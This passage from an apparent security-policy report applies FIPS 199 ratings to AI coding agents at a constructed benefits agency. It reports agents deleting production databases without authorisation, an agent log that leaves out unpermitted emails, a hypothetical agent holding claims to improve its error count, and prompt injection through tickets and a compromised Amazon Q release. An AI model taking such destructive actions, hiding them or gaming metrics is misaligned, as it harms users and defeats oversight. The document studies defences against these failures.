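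Reports differ on how long the disruption lasted. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives 30 hours, roughly the time that had passed when Crane published his account. By then PocketOS was running again from the old copy, with large gaps in its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane dated 27 April, three days after the deletion, saying that Railway had recovered the data. For a rental firm with customers at the counter, the time without complete records mattered more than the time the program was down.

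Recovery was faster in another case, which TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* also covers. A Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, and the cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition in October 2026. That loss may be permanent. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts it at "hundreds of days" of production work and says the broadcaster postponed the premiere.

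The damage in these cases ranged from a day's outage to work that people had to redo. We can't use them to estimate how often agents delete data, because people are more likely to report a serious failure than a month without problems.

### Why a deletion counts under both objectives

Deleting a database destroys information, which is a loss of integrity under FIPS 199, and cuts off access to it, which is a loss of availability. The rater therefore has to consider a deletion when rating both integrity and availability.

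The PocketOS deletion was unauthorised because nobody at PocketOS had asked for it or approved it. The agent's token was valid, but that meant only that Railway's software would carry out the command. If a working credential were enough to authorise an action, almost nothing an agent did with its own credentials could count as a loss of integrity.

The integrity level covers the harm from missing or incomplete records, and the availability level covers the harm while nobody can use them. At PocketOS, the rental firms could use the software again once the three-month-old copy was running, but their recent bookings were still missing, so the integrity harm continued after access returned. An overloaded database is a simpler case because users lose access for a while but every record survives.

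Permanent data loss counts under both availability and integrity, because the data is destroyed as well as unavailable. Stine and colleagues discuss it under availability and say that permanently losing a payroll or accounting database would be catastrophic for almost any agency. Rating it under both objectives does not exaggerate the harm, because nobody adds the levels together. If an agency left out integrity and treated deletion only as an outage, it might pay for a faster restart and never check whether the restored records were complete.

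### The coding agent's availability level

The benefits agency's token lets the agent delete live records. The agency estimates that rebuilding the production database from an offline copy would take two days, during which it could make no payments. It pays $40 million a day, so $80 million would reach claimants late. This is a delay rather than a financial loss, because the agency still pays the money. The agency estimates its own extra costs, such as overtime and bank charges, at less than $5 million.

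Before rating anything, the agency also set limits for late payment. A delay of up to one day is a limited effect, more than one day and up to five is serious, and anything longer is severe. A two-day halt therefore has a serious effect, which raises the availability level from low to moderate.

A stricter rater could argue for high. For two days this agency could not perform its primary function, which counts as severe harm to the mission under FIPS 199. However, the definition refers to the extent and duration of the loss, so a rater can weigh a two-day halt against the agency's continuing task of paying benefits every month. The effect on individuals is a stronger argument for high. Late rent and bank charges are serious harm, but some claimants may have no money for food or medicine until the payment arrives. If the agency expected a two-day delay to put lives at risk, it would have to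 choose high regardless of its limits for late payment.

The two-day estimate also relies on the offline copy, which is a safeguard. But the guide's moderate availability level for entitlement records would make little sense if every deletion were permanent. The constructed agency counts the offline copy because the agent has no credential for it, and it records that lack of access as a condition of the rating. If the token could also delete the backups, as happened to those on PocketOS's volume, the agency would have to assume a permanent loss and rate availability high.

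Because the agent cannot reach the offline copy, the deployment's security category is now (moderate, moderate, moderate). The integrity level still comes from the first pass, which did not consider wrong actions that delete nothing, such as placing a payment hold on the wrong claimant.

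## Rating integrity when the agent takes actions

NIST defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information, which clearly covers an intruder who alters a payroll record. The definition is harder to apply when an agent sends money, changes a setting or emails a customer, because the agent uses valid credentials and most of the harm occurs outside any database. Suppose the benefits agency's coding agent places a hold on the wrong claimant's payment. The agent's account has permission to place holds, so the payments system stops the payment. Nobody has broken an access rule, but the claimant can't pay the rent, and the rater has to decide whether this counts as a loss of integrity.

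### Two readings of "unauthorised"

On a permission reading, a change is unauthorised if the account that made it lacked permission. On an intent reading, a change is unauthorised if it departs from what the operator meant the agent to do, whatever the account allows. The two readings give different answers for most of the ways in which the coding agent could go wrong:

| Event | Permission reading | Intent reading |
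|---|---|---|
| A stranger takes over the agent's account and places holds | Loss of integrity | Loss of integrity |
| Text planted in a ticket leads the agent to place a hold | Arguable | Loss of integrity |
| The agent misreads a payment rule and holds the wrong payment | No loss | Loss of integrity |
| The agent holds difficult claims so that its error count looks better | No loss | Loss of integrity |
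| The agency orders holds under a rule that a court later rejects | No loss | No loss |

The planted text is arguable because the outsider had no permission to stop payments, although the agent's account did.

The choice of reading can change the rating. For example, an agent might only be able to place holds, in a payments system that accepts its account only from the agency's own servers. On the permission reading, the rater gives integrity the minimum level, low, because strangers can't use the account and the agent's own actions don't count. On the intent reading, the rater considers what the worst set of wrong holds would do, and the rating could be moderate or high. If strangers could use the account, both readings would give the same level, because a thief could place the same holds as the agent.

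A reviewer can check the permission reading against a list of access rights, and that reading keeps ordinary software errors separate from security breaches. But the intent reading fits the law better. FISMA refers to guarding against "improper" modification. NIST used "unauthorized" instead when it defined a loss of integrity, and did not explain the change. An agent's hold on the wrong payment is improper in any ordinary sense of the word. The intent reading is also what makes the PocketOS deletion a loss of integrity, even though the agent's token was valid.

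The intent reading is hard to apply because operators rarely write down everything they intend. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, suggests a remedy. It counts a system as having integrity if the system can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. The code need not be a good one, which is why the agency's own unfair rule does not count as a loss in the table. The benefits agency can write a code under which the agent may hold a payment only if a programmer has assigned it a ticket that names the claim, and only if the amount due differs from the claimant's entitlement. Any other hold is unauthorised, and a reviewer can check this without guessing what anyone intended.

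### How the power-plant example rates an action

FIPS 199 has no separate rating for actions, but its power-plant example shows how to include them. Managers rate the control system's sensor data as not applicable for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. They rate its routine administrative information low on all three. Integrity is high for the sensor data because the plant switches power based on the readings, and a wrong reading would hurt nobody if it only sat in a file. The integrity rating for the data therefore also covers the switching.

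Stine and colleagues make the general point that the most serious harm usually comes when "some action is taken that is based on the modified information", or when that information goes out to other organisations or the public.

This changes the integrity rating of the coding agent's tickets. The first pass rated them low on the assumption that an altered ticket could only waste a programmer's time. But the agent relies partly on tickets when it places holds, just as the plant relies on its readings when it switches power. If someone changed the claim number in a genuine ticket, the agent could put a hold on the wrong person's money. The tickets should therefore have the same integrity level as the most harmful action the agent takes based on them.

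The power-plant example does not cover an agent that acts wrongly on accurate data. In that case the altered information is whatever the agent writes, such as the hold marker in the payments system, the new value of a setting or the text of an email. The rater can give each of these records a level based on what people and systems will do because of it, such as how the payments system acts on the hold marker or how a claimant acts on the email. Almost everything an agent does through software leaves such a record, so the rater does not need a new category for actions.

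### Who acted, and on whose authority

Because integrity includes authenticity and non-repudiation, the agency must be able to show who placed a payment hold, who authorized it, and which record proves both. If the coding agent shares an account with three programmers, the agency can't tell from the payments system which of them placed a hold. It would then have to recheck every hold in place to find the agent's mistakes, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

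Federal guidance on this point is still early. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on the identification, authorisation, auditing and non-repudiation of AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing each action to the agent's own identity and then to the human who delegated the authority.

The choice of record matters because an agent often writes its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people grant, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The three logs agree on one email, for which the server recorded a user's approval of the recipient and attachment four seconds before the gateway delivered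 it. For another email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's statement, because the confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under someone's account.

In a further variant, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account. A signature can show that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that every action has an entry. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories that produce identical logs. In one, every email was permitted. In the other, the agent also sent an email without permission and left it out of its log. Nobody who reads only the log can tell which history happened. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries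 in a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A check of the chained entries found none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

The benefits agency can get a second record from the payments system, which logs the account, claim number and ticket for each hold. Staff then compare this record with the agent's log to find holds the agent did not log and logged holds that never happened. The logs also need an integrity level. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes audit logs among the stored data that a system should protect against unauthorised change. An altered log could hide a wrong hold until the claimant complained, so the agency gives the logs the same integrity level as the holds.

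### Biba's model and text from outsiders

Biba's 1977 report also contains rules for preventing bad input from causing bad changes. Every piece of data and every running program has a rank. (Biba calls this an "integrity level", but "rank" avoids confusion with the federal rating.) The rank of data depends on how much damage sabotage could do to national security, and the suggested ranks run from "damage" through "serious damage" to "exceptionally grave damage". NIST adopted a similar scale 27 years later in FIPS 199. Unlike FIPS 199, Biba's model also ranks programs, according to how far the organisation trusts the people who run them.

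The best-known version, the strict integrity policy, has two main rules for a program *s* and a piece of data *o*:

*s* may read *o* only if rank(*s*) ≤ rank(*o*)

*s* may change *o* only if rank(*o*) ≤ rank(*s*)

A third rule stops a program from calling another program of higher rank. Together, the read and write rules prevent information from flowing to a higher rank. If a program reads A and then changes B, B's rank is at most the program's, which is at most A's. The same holds for each further step, so the last item in a chain of any length never ranks above the first.

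Under these rules, the coding agent can read tickets or place holds, but not both. Tickets have a low rank because anyone can write one, and payment records have a high rank. The agent needs a high rank to place a hold, but a program with a high rank may not read tickets.

A second version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's rank to that of the least trustworthy data it has read:

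new rank(*s*) = min(rank(*s*), rank(*o*))

Under this policy the agent could read the ticket, but it could not place the hold afterwards. MITRE calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of data it needs and recover only by starting again. A third version, the ring policy, drops the read rule and leaves each program to check what it reads. An agent that reads tickets and keeps all its permissions works roughly this way, but a language model open to prompt injection is badly suited to do that checking.

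Recent designs try to keep Biba's protection without making the agent useless. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen could do nothing useful if it treated the whole screen as untrusted, so the paper's system hides only the text that other users wrote. Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined model keep some tools, on the principle that a model's privileges should drop to those of the source it has read.

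The privileged side still needs some information from the ticket to act on it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) allows untrusted information to become trusted only through endorsement over a trusted channel. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, the user endorses the exact value the agent took from untrusted text. At the benefits agency, a quarantined model could extract the claim number from a ticket, a programmer could confirm it, and the privileged agent could then place the hold without reading the rest of the ticket.

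All these designs are safeguards, so none of them lowers the integrity level. Biba's model still helps with the rating, because a rater can use it to trace who could influence a record. The rater starts with each record whose alteration would do serious harm, then asks which programs can change it, what those programs read, and who can write that. The agent can change payment holds and reads tickets from a public form, so anyone with a web browser may be able to influence a payment.

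Biba assumes that someone has already verified that the program behaves properly, and leaves programs that are faulty or malicious from the start to other techniques. Nobody can verify a language model in that sense. An agent that had read only trusted text could still misread a payment rule and stop the wrong payment without breaking either of Biba's rules.

### Clark and Wilson's certified transactions

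In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney modelled computer integrity on the way companies guard against fraud and error in their accounts. In response, the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, helped sponsor a workshop on integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

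In their model, people can change important data only by running procedures that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires two matching entries for every payment. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure adds an entry to a log, and nobody can remove anything from that log. A procedure that takes unchecked input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

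For the coding agent, "place a hold" becomes a procedure of this kind. It accepts a claim number and a reason from a fixed list, checks that a payment is due, and writes to the log. It can't change the amount or the bank account, so instructions hidden in a ticket could at worst produce a hold. Clark and Wilson's list of users, procedures and data also puts much of the agency's code of behaviour in writing, which makes the intent reading easier to apply.

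Two features of the constructed deployment violate the model. The database token may let the agent write to payment records without using any procedure. The agent also writes patches for the payments software, which includes the hold procedure, so it could change a procedure that it runs. Someone else would have to certify each patch, even if the code had no faults.

An agent can make a wrong choice even when it uses only certified procedures. A hold on the wrong claimant is a valid transaction, and only separation of duties might catch it, because a second person has to agree. That person has to approve what the system will actually do. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites European payment rules that tie an approval code to a specific amount and payee, and extends the idea to every important detail of an agent's transaction. A programmer who clicks "approve" on a message about "three holds"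 has checked much less than one who sees the claim numbers and amounts.

The second approver also has to be independent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) raises the trust level of a stored memory only when at least two parties on separate channels or in separate organisations support it. A second copy of the same model reading the same ticket would not meet that condition, because the text that misled the first copy could also mislead the second.

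### Four factors that set the level

The harm from each wrong action the rater counts depends mostly on how many people it affects, how fast the agent can repeat it, how soon someone notices it, and whether anyone can undo it.

The number of people affected depends on how fast the agent acts and how long its errors go unnoticed. If an agent makes *r* wrong changes an hour and nobody notices for *t* hours, it makes *r* × *t* wrong changes. A clerk who misapplies a rule might hold 40 payments in a day before a colleague notices that evening, while an agent making the same mistake can hold thousands before anyone looks.

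A slow error can do as much damage as a fast one if it is hard to see. Stine and colleagues note that unauthorised changes can be subtle or massive in scale, and warn that an undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many information types. Suppose the coding agent wrongly held 20 payments a day at an agency that makes 100,000 a day. That would be one in 5,000, and staff might attribute the complaints to ordinary errors. After two years the agent would have held 14,600 payments, more than a fast agent that held 10,000 in an hour and prompted many phone calls.

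The rater should estimate the time until someone notices as if there were no special monitoring. At the benefits agency, people would find out when claimants phoned to ask where their money was. An alarm that stops the agent after 50 holds would sharply reduce the number of holds, but the rater shouldn't count this safeguard. With time-critical information, the harm may be complete before the first call.

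### Whether an undo counts

A rater who gives full credit for every possible way to undo an action will rate almost everything low, while one who gives no credit will treat a payment hold as if the claimant never received the money. The test for read-only access, based on where a restriction operates, helps here too. An undo belongs to the action if it is part of how the action works and the agent can't remove it, but it is a safeguard if the agency added it to limit damage.

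| Action | What could undo it | How to treat the undo | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment hold | Releasing the hold | Part of the action | Late rent, bank charges |
| Payment to the wrong account | The recipient's bank returning the money | No credit, because it depends on others | The money, if the bank can't return it |
| False email to a claimant | Nothing; a correction can only follow it | None to count | Whatever the claimant did before the correction |
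| Deletion with a 48-hour delay | Cancelling within the delay | Safeguard | The loss of the data, rated as if there were no delay |

A hold is reversible by nature because the payments system still records the amount due. The delay that Railway added to its deletions is a safeguard, since the same command worked without it for a time. Systems that intercept an agent's actions are also safeguards. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that refuses, releases or defers each action before it takes effect. Deferring an email gives someone a chance to cancel it, but doesn't make the email any more reversible once it is sent.

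The difference between a built-in feature and a safeguard is one of degree, because designers choose how actions work. Someone decided that a hold should keep the amount due, so in a sense that is a safeguard too. The test still separates the two because a built-in feature is less likely to disappear when somebody changes a setting. The agency should record any undo it has counted as a condition of the rating, as it did with the offline copy of the database.

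Even a complete reversal corrects only the record, not the harm the error has already caused. For example, a claimant who receives the money two days late may have missed a rent payment. The rater therefore counts all the harm that happens before the reversal, and assumes that the reversal starts only when someone notices the error.

### The coding agent's integrity level for holds

The constructed agency makes 100,000 payments a day, averaging $400 each. Before rating anything, it defined impact levels by the number of claimants who wait more than a day for their money. Fewer than 1,000 is a limited effect, 1,000 to 500,000 is serious, and more than 500,000 is severe. The 500,000 limit equals five days of payments, which matches the agency's limit for a complete halt.

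Staff need up to two days to check and release a hold. One wrong hold makes one claimant wait up to two days for about $400, so its impact is low. If the agent placed 10,000 wrong holds in an hour, 10,000 people would wait more than a day for a total of $4 million. As with the two-day halt, this is a delay and not a financial loss, but the number of claimants makes the impact moderate.

The agent might continue for more than an hour. At the same speed, it could take ten hours to hold every payment due that day. The agency expects that staff would need two days to connect the phone calls with the agent if there were no alarm. By then the agent could have held 200,000 payments, which is still a moderate impact. The impact would become high if the holds went unnoticed for more than five days.

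The first claimants affected could wait four days, two until staff found the cause and two more until they released the hold. The case for a high level is stronger here than for the two-day halt, because some people may run out of food or medicine. The agency does not expect the delay to endanger lives, and it must record why. If it can't support that judgement, the integrity level is high however many claimants are affected.

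Integrity therefore stays moderate at this step, and the deployment's security category is still (moderate, moderate, moderate). The tickets and logs rise from low to moderate integrity along with the holds. This rating accounts only for holds. The agent could also change how much the agency pays and to whom, either through a patch or by using its token to write to the payment records. The agency may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Both routes could affect every payment the software handles, so the agency rates them together with the agent's code.

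## Rating integrity when the agent writes code

A payment hold takes effect at once and affects one claimant. A patch has no effect until someone merges it into the main copy of the code and the payments software runs it. After that, it affects every payment the software calculates, on every machine, even if the agency has switched the agent off.

For holds, the number of wrong changes was the agent's speed multiplied by the time until someone noticed. A single mistake in a patch can cause errors at the speed of the payments software, which makes 100,000 payments a day. The error may also last longer, because a claimant who receives nothing will phone the agency, but one who receives $402 instead of $400 probably won't.

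### The level that code inherits

In the first pass, the source code got its (low, moderate, low) rating from the catalogue's types for system development and system maintenance. The agent's patches also fit a third type, lifecycle/change management, which covers the process of changing an agency's systems and procedures. Stine and colleagues give it the same levels. For all three types, moderate integrity is a starting point, and the final level depends on the system the code belongs to.

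The main guide supports this reading. Stine and colleagues say that support information may need a higher level when an agency uses it with very sensitive or critical mission information. The rule on dependent systems has the same effect, because the agent's patches become part of the payments software.

The integrity level of code should start at the highest of the three impact levels of any system that runs it, even if that system's own integrity level is lower. Neither volume states this outright, but there is a good argument for it. Anyone who changes a program can use whatever access the program has. If the payments software can alter a payment record, so can a patch to that software, and a bad patch can therefore do at least as much harm as a bad record. It can also send records to outsiders or stop payments. Stine and colleagues count such indirect effects among the consequences of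 lost integrity.

An agency can justify a lower level if something outside the code limits what the code can reach. For example, code that displays help pages on a server with no connection to payments cannot change a payment. A statement in a design document that a module "only formats text" is not enough, because code inside the payments program usually has the same access as the rest of the program. The rater needs to consider only systems that the agency could expect to run the code. If a hospital copies a published date-handling routine without telling anyone, the agency could hardly have expected the resulting harm.

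### How often agent-written code is flawed

The guide's warning about undetected losses of integrity matters for code only if faults can get past tests and review. The frequency of faults helps a rater judge whether an undetected fault "could be expected", as FIPS 199 requires, or is only conceivable, but it doesn't set the impact level.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 450 programming tasks, three based on each of 150 real vulnerabilities: filling in a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but the best model produced code that was both working and secure on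 only 25.1% of tasks.

The agents did best at preventing memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. They did worst, at 0.7%, where security depended on an unstated rule about which data to withhold. A benefits agency has many such rules. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The share of working and secure solutions rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three models and by about one point for the fourth, but most solutions still failed.

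These figures show that code can pass its functional tests and still contain a serious flaw. They don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary patches are insecure, because every task involves code where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the selection favoured difficult cases.

Flaws can also spread from old code to new. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They removed sections of real C and C++ projects where memory flaws had once occurred and asked agents to write the missing code. The tasks in each of 20 pairs differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when that code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

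The effect was much smaller in a second experiment with 96 tasks, in which agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 points lower than when there were no existing applications. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed but did not close the gap in the C and C++ projects. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. An agent may therefore write a flaw that it can recognise, and an old fault in the payments software could reappear in several new patches.

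Evidence from everyday projects is more favourable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them between December 2024 and July 2025, and people wrote the rest. Kraishan searched the 8,933 pull requests whose code he could analyse for text patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. He found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

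Maintainers undid 6.1% of merged changes from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human changes and 14.5% of changes from the agent Devin. Kraishan notes that pattern matching misses flaws that depend on context, and people may have given agents easier tasks. The models are also more than a year old. The integrity level stays the same even if agents now make fewer mistakes than programmers, because a bad patch does the same harm whoever wrote it.

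### What reviewers catch

Review before merging is the usual protection against a bad patch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review on 265 real changes linked to vulnerabilities in nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewing agent saw the change, its description and the project's code, but no hint of the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the flaw's actual cause. Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23.

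In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. A programmer who fixed what the agent reported could leave the real flaw in place. On average, the models found nearly three-quarters of memory flaws but only about half of logic errors. This is a bad sign for payments software, where a wrong formula is a logic error, although the benchmark covers security flaws in a different kind of software. According to the paper, a vulnerability missed at review can persist for years.

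*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find ordinary bugs when reviewing code. It used 1,000 review tasks from 98 public projects and 800 from a large company's private code, and developers had confirmed every bug. On the public tasks, the best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code, but only 64.2% of those they had discovered afterwards. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on the private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Agents are likely to have the same difficulty with an agency's payment rules.

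Human review doesn't reliably make up for this. The same paper cites a controlled study in which experts who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones. In the coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), none of 14 developers mentioned security in their first request to an AI assistant, and only two noticed an unstated security problem without being prompted. The sample is very small, but most of these developers had said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code.

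Often no person leaves a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, and in 57.6% of those, only other agents had reviewed the change. A person therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' pull requests, though maintainers may have looked at others without commenting.

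An agency could therefore reasonably expect that a fault might pass both tests and review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee a coding agent, separates blatant defects, which make the supplied checks fail, from silent ones, which do not. A small error in a payment formula would be silent unless a test covered that exact case.

### Bad code in a published release

Bad code can also reach users without any mistake by a model. In July 2025 an outsider added code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent installed as an extension to Visual Studio Code, by exploiting an overly permissive token in the extension's build configuration. The code contained instructions for the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon's automated process published it in version 1.84.0. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running. The company replaced the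 credentials and released a corrected version.

A rater should not assign a low impact level because of that syntax error. Working code would have run with the access of everyone who installed the extension. The token that allowed the change should have had the same integrity protection as the product. Likewise, if the benefits agency's coding agent can read a credential for releasing the payments software, the rater should consider what someone could release with it, even if the agent's only job is to write patches.

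### Tests, build scripts and dependencies

If the agent weakens a test, an error that the test would have caught can reach every claimant, even though test code never calculates a live payment. The risk is greater when the agent writes both the patch and its tests, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. Agencies may still give supporting files, such as tests, a lower level than the product because the files look harmless.

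Wu and colleagues describe such a case, in which the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a component that imports files and wrote 33 checks of its own. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make it create objects that it should have refused. The model's checks had not covered that danger. If the agency relies on a test to decide whether to release the payments software, the test should have the same integrity level as the software.

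Build scripts assemble the finished program from its source files. A build script should have the same integrity level as the program it builds, because it can leave out a security check or substitute a different file. A rater could mistake build scripts for configuration settings, which the catalogue lists under infrastructure maintenance with a provisional integrity level of low. Even for that type, Stine and colleagues say that the levels depend mainly on the information that passes through the infrastructure, and that a compromise of one element will spread to others.

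Dependencies are pieces of outside code that a program uses. An agent that adds one line to the list of dependencies can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the agency has read. That code usually runs with the same access as the rest of the program, so both the list and the outside code inherit the program's integrity level unless the agency runs the dependency separately with less access.

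### The coding agent's integrity level for code

Suppose the constructed agency's coding agent repairs a rounding rule, and its patch overstates every payment by 0.5%. The average claimant receives $2 too much. The agency pays $40 million a day, so the error costs $200,000 a day. The difference would normally come to light when the agency closes its monthly accounts. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total is:

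0.005 × $40 million × 30 = $6 million

This exceeds $5 million, the agency's limit for a significant loss, so the impact is major and integrity rises from moderate to high. The agency can't expect to recover much of the money, because it would have to reclaim $2 on each of 3 million payments, and a letter asking for $2 could cost almost as much as it brought in.

Stine and colleagues repeatedly state in the catalogue that the integrity level depends on the mission and its data, "not on the time required to detect" a change. Read literally, this would exclude the 30 days from the calculation. But they also single out undetected losses as potentially catastrophic, which makes sense only if harm can accumulate before anyone notices. A reasonable way to reconcile the two statements is to let an agency count the harm that builds up over its normal payment and accounting cycle, but not lower the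 level because it has fast alarms.

The high rating does not depend on this interpretation, because a larger error would reach the limit sooner:

| Share of payment value lost | Loss per day | Time to reach $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40,000 | 125 days |
| 0.5% | $200,000 | 25 days |
| 2% | $800,000 | Just over 6 days |
| 12.5% | $5 million | 1 day |

A patch that sent slightly more than an eighth of a day's money to the wrong accounts would exceed the limit within a day if the agency could not get the money back. The agent could cause the same loss without a patch by using its database token to change account numbers, so taking away its ability to write patches would not be enough to lower the level.

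The calculation would be the same if a human programmer wrote the patch. If the agency had left its payments system at the catalogue's moderate integrity level, it would need to correct that rating too.

Suppose the agency requires a programmer to approve every merge, and the server that stores the code enforces the rule. Integrity stays high, because approval makes the loss less likely without making it smaller. If the programmer overlooks the rounding error, the patch still costs $6 million. The rater could count the read-only database account as a limit on the agent's reach because it blocks all writing through that account, but an approval rule lets patches through after somebody has looked at them. The deployment's security category is now (moderate, high, moderate).

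### Whether nearly every coding agent becomes high

By this reasoning, an agency could give almost every coding agent a high integrity level. Most agencies have some program whose failure would cause major harm, and they will often want an agent to help maintain it. If nearly every agent is rated high, the rating no longer helps officials decide which ones need the most attention, and the cost of protection may discourage useful deployments. The agency may also wonder why an agent needs a high rating when human programmers have none.

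Most agents that maintain critical software will probably be rated high for integrity, and the three-level scale cannot distinguish a carefully reviewed agent from one that merges its own patches. Review affects the likelihood of harm, which the agency considers later. The rating depends on the software being maintained rather than on the use of an agent. The same model could be rated low if it maintained only a page for booking parking spaces and had no credentials for anything else. An agency can lower the ratings of some deployments by having agents maintain separate code with separate credentials, which also reduces the harm each agent can do.

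The federal method does not rate people, but it does rate the systems that human programmers use to change the payments software. If a bad patch could cause a major loss, the code store and the build server should already have a high integrity level, and adding an agent to them does not change it. If the agency finds that they are rated only moderate, that rating was wrong before the agent was added.

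## Combining the three ratings and choosing controls

The coding agent's security category is now (moderate, high, moderate), and the benefits agency has to turn it into a list of controls. Civilian agencies reduce the three levels to one and start from the baseline for that level. National security agencies keep the three levels separate, which produces a different list for the same agent. Both methods rate one system at a time, so they can miss a fault that affects many agents.

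### Two uses of the high-water mark

FIPS 199 applies the high-water mark within each objective, so a system takes the highest rating of any information type it holds. For example, the coding agent's claimant records, rated (moderate, moderate, moderate), and source code, rated (low, high, low), combine to give (moderate, high, moderate). This is reasonable because a system usually protects everything it stores with the same login rules and backups, which have to be adequate for the information that needs the most protection.

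NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006) applies the high-water mark again, taking the highest rating across the three objectives as the system's overall impact level. The agency must then use at least the baseline controls for that level. It may leave out a control only where NIST's guidance on tailoring (adjusting a baseline to fit one system) allows it, and the law does not provide for waivers.

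With three possible levels for each of three objectives, there are 27 possible security categories:

| Overall impact level | Categories it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Low | All three objectives low | 1 |
| Moderate | At least one moderate, none high | 2³ − 1 = 7 |
| High | At least one high | 27 − 8 = 19 |

The high level therefore covers 19 of the 27 categories, though this does not mean that most actual systems are rated high. A system rated (low, low, high) because it could do severe harm only by going offline gets the same baseline as one rated high on all three.

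This loss of detail matters because many controls serve only one objective. A backup generator keeps the payments software running but doesn't correct a wrong payment formula. An agency that knows only that a system is rated "high" can't tell whether the system needs a generator.

### Whether one loss leads to the others

NIST explains in a footnote that it combines the three objectives because they depend heavily on one another. In most cases, a compromise of one "ultimately affects the other security objectives as well". For example, a thief who steals an administrator's password breaches confidentiality, but can then alter records and shut the system down.

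In agent deployments, it is mainly a loss of integrity that leads to other losses, because a planted instruction or a bad patch can also leak records or stop payments. A leak leads to further losses mostly when the leaked information is a credential or otherwise helps someone misuse the system. A loss of availability often causes no further loss, as when a query overloads the database.

Even when one loss causes another, the two may differ in severity. Suppose a bad patch sends the whole claimant database to an outsider. A loss of integrity has then caused a loss of confidentiality, but the agency estimated that such a leak would cost $3 million, which is a moderate impact. The same patch could cause a major loss by changing payments. The agency has no reason to rate the leak as high just because a loss of integrity caused it.

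A better argument for the FIPS 200 rule is that if the agency protected its credentials only as well as moderate confidentiality requires, a thief might use one to cause a high-impact loss of integrity. Credentials and accounts should therefore have controls that match the worst harm someone could do with them. But this does not justify strengthening every kind of control, since a better generator, for example, would not prevent the misuse of a stolen credential.

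### Keeping the three levels apart

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules for systems that handle military, intelligence and similar work. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), also called CNSSI 1253, adopts the FIPS 199 method but rejects the single overall level. It keeps the three ratings separate, so the coding agent's category is M-H-M. According to the document, this lets agencies match controls to systems more closely and do less tailoring afterwards.

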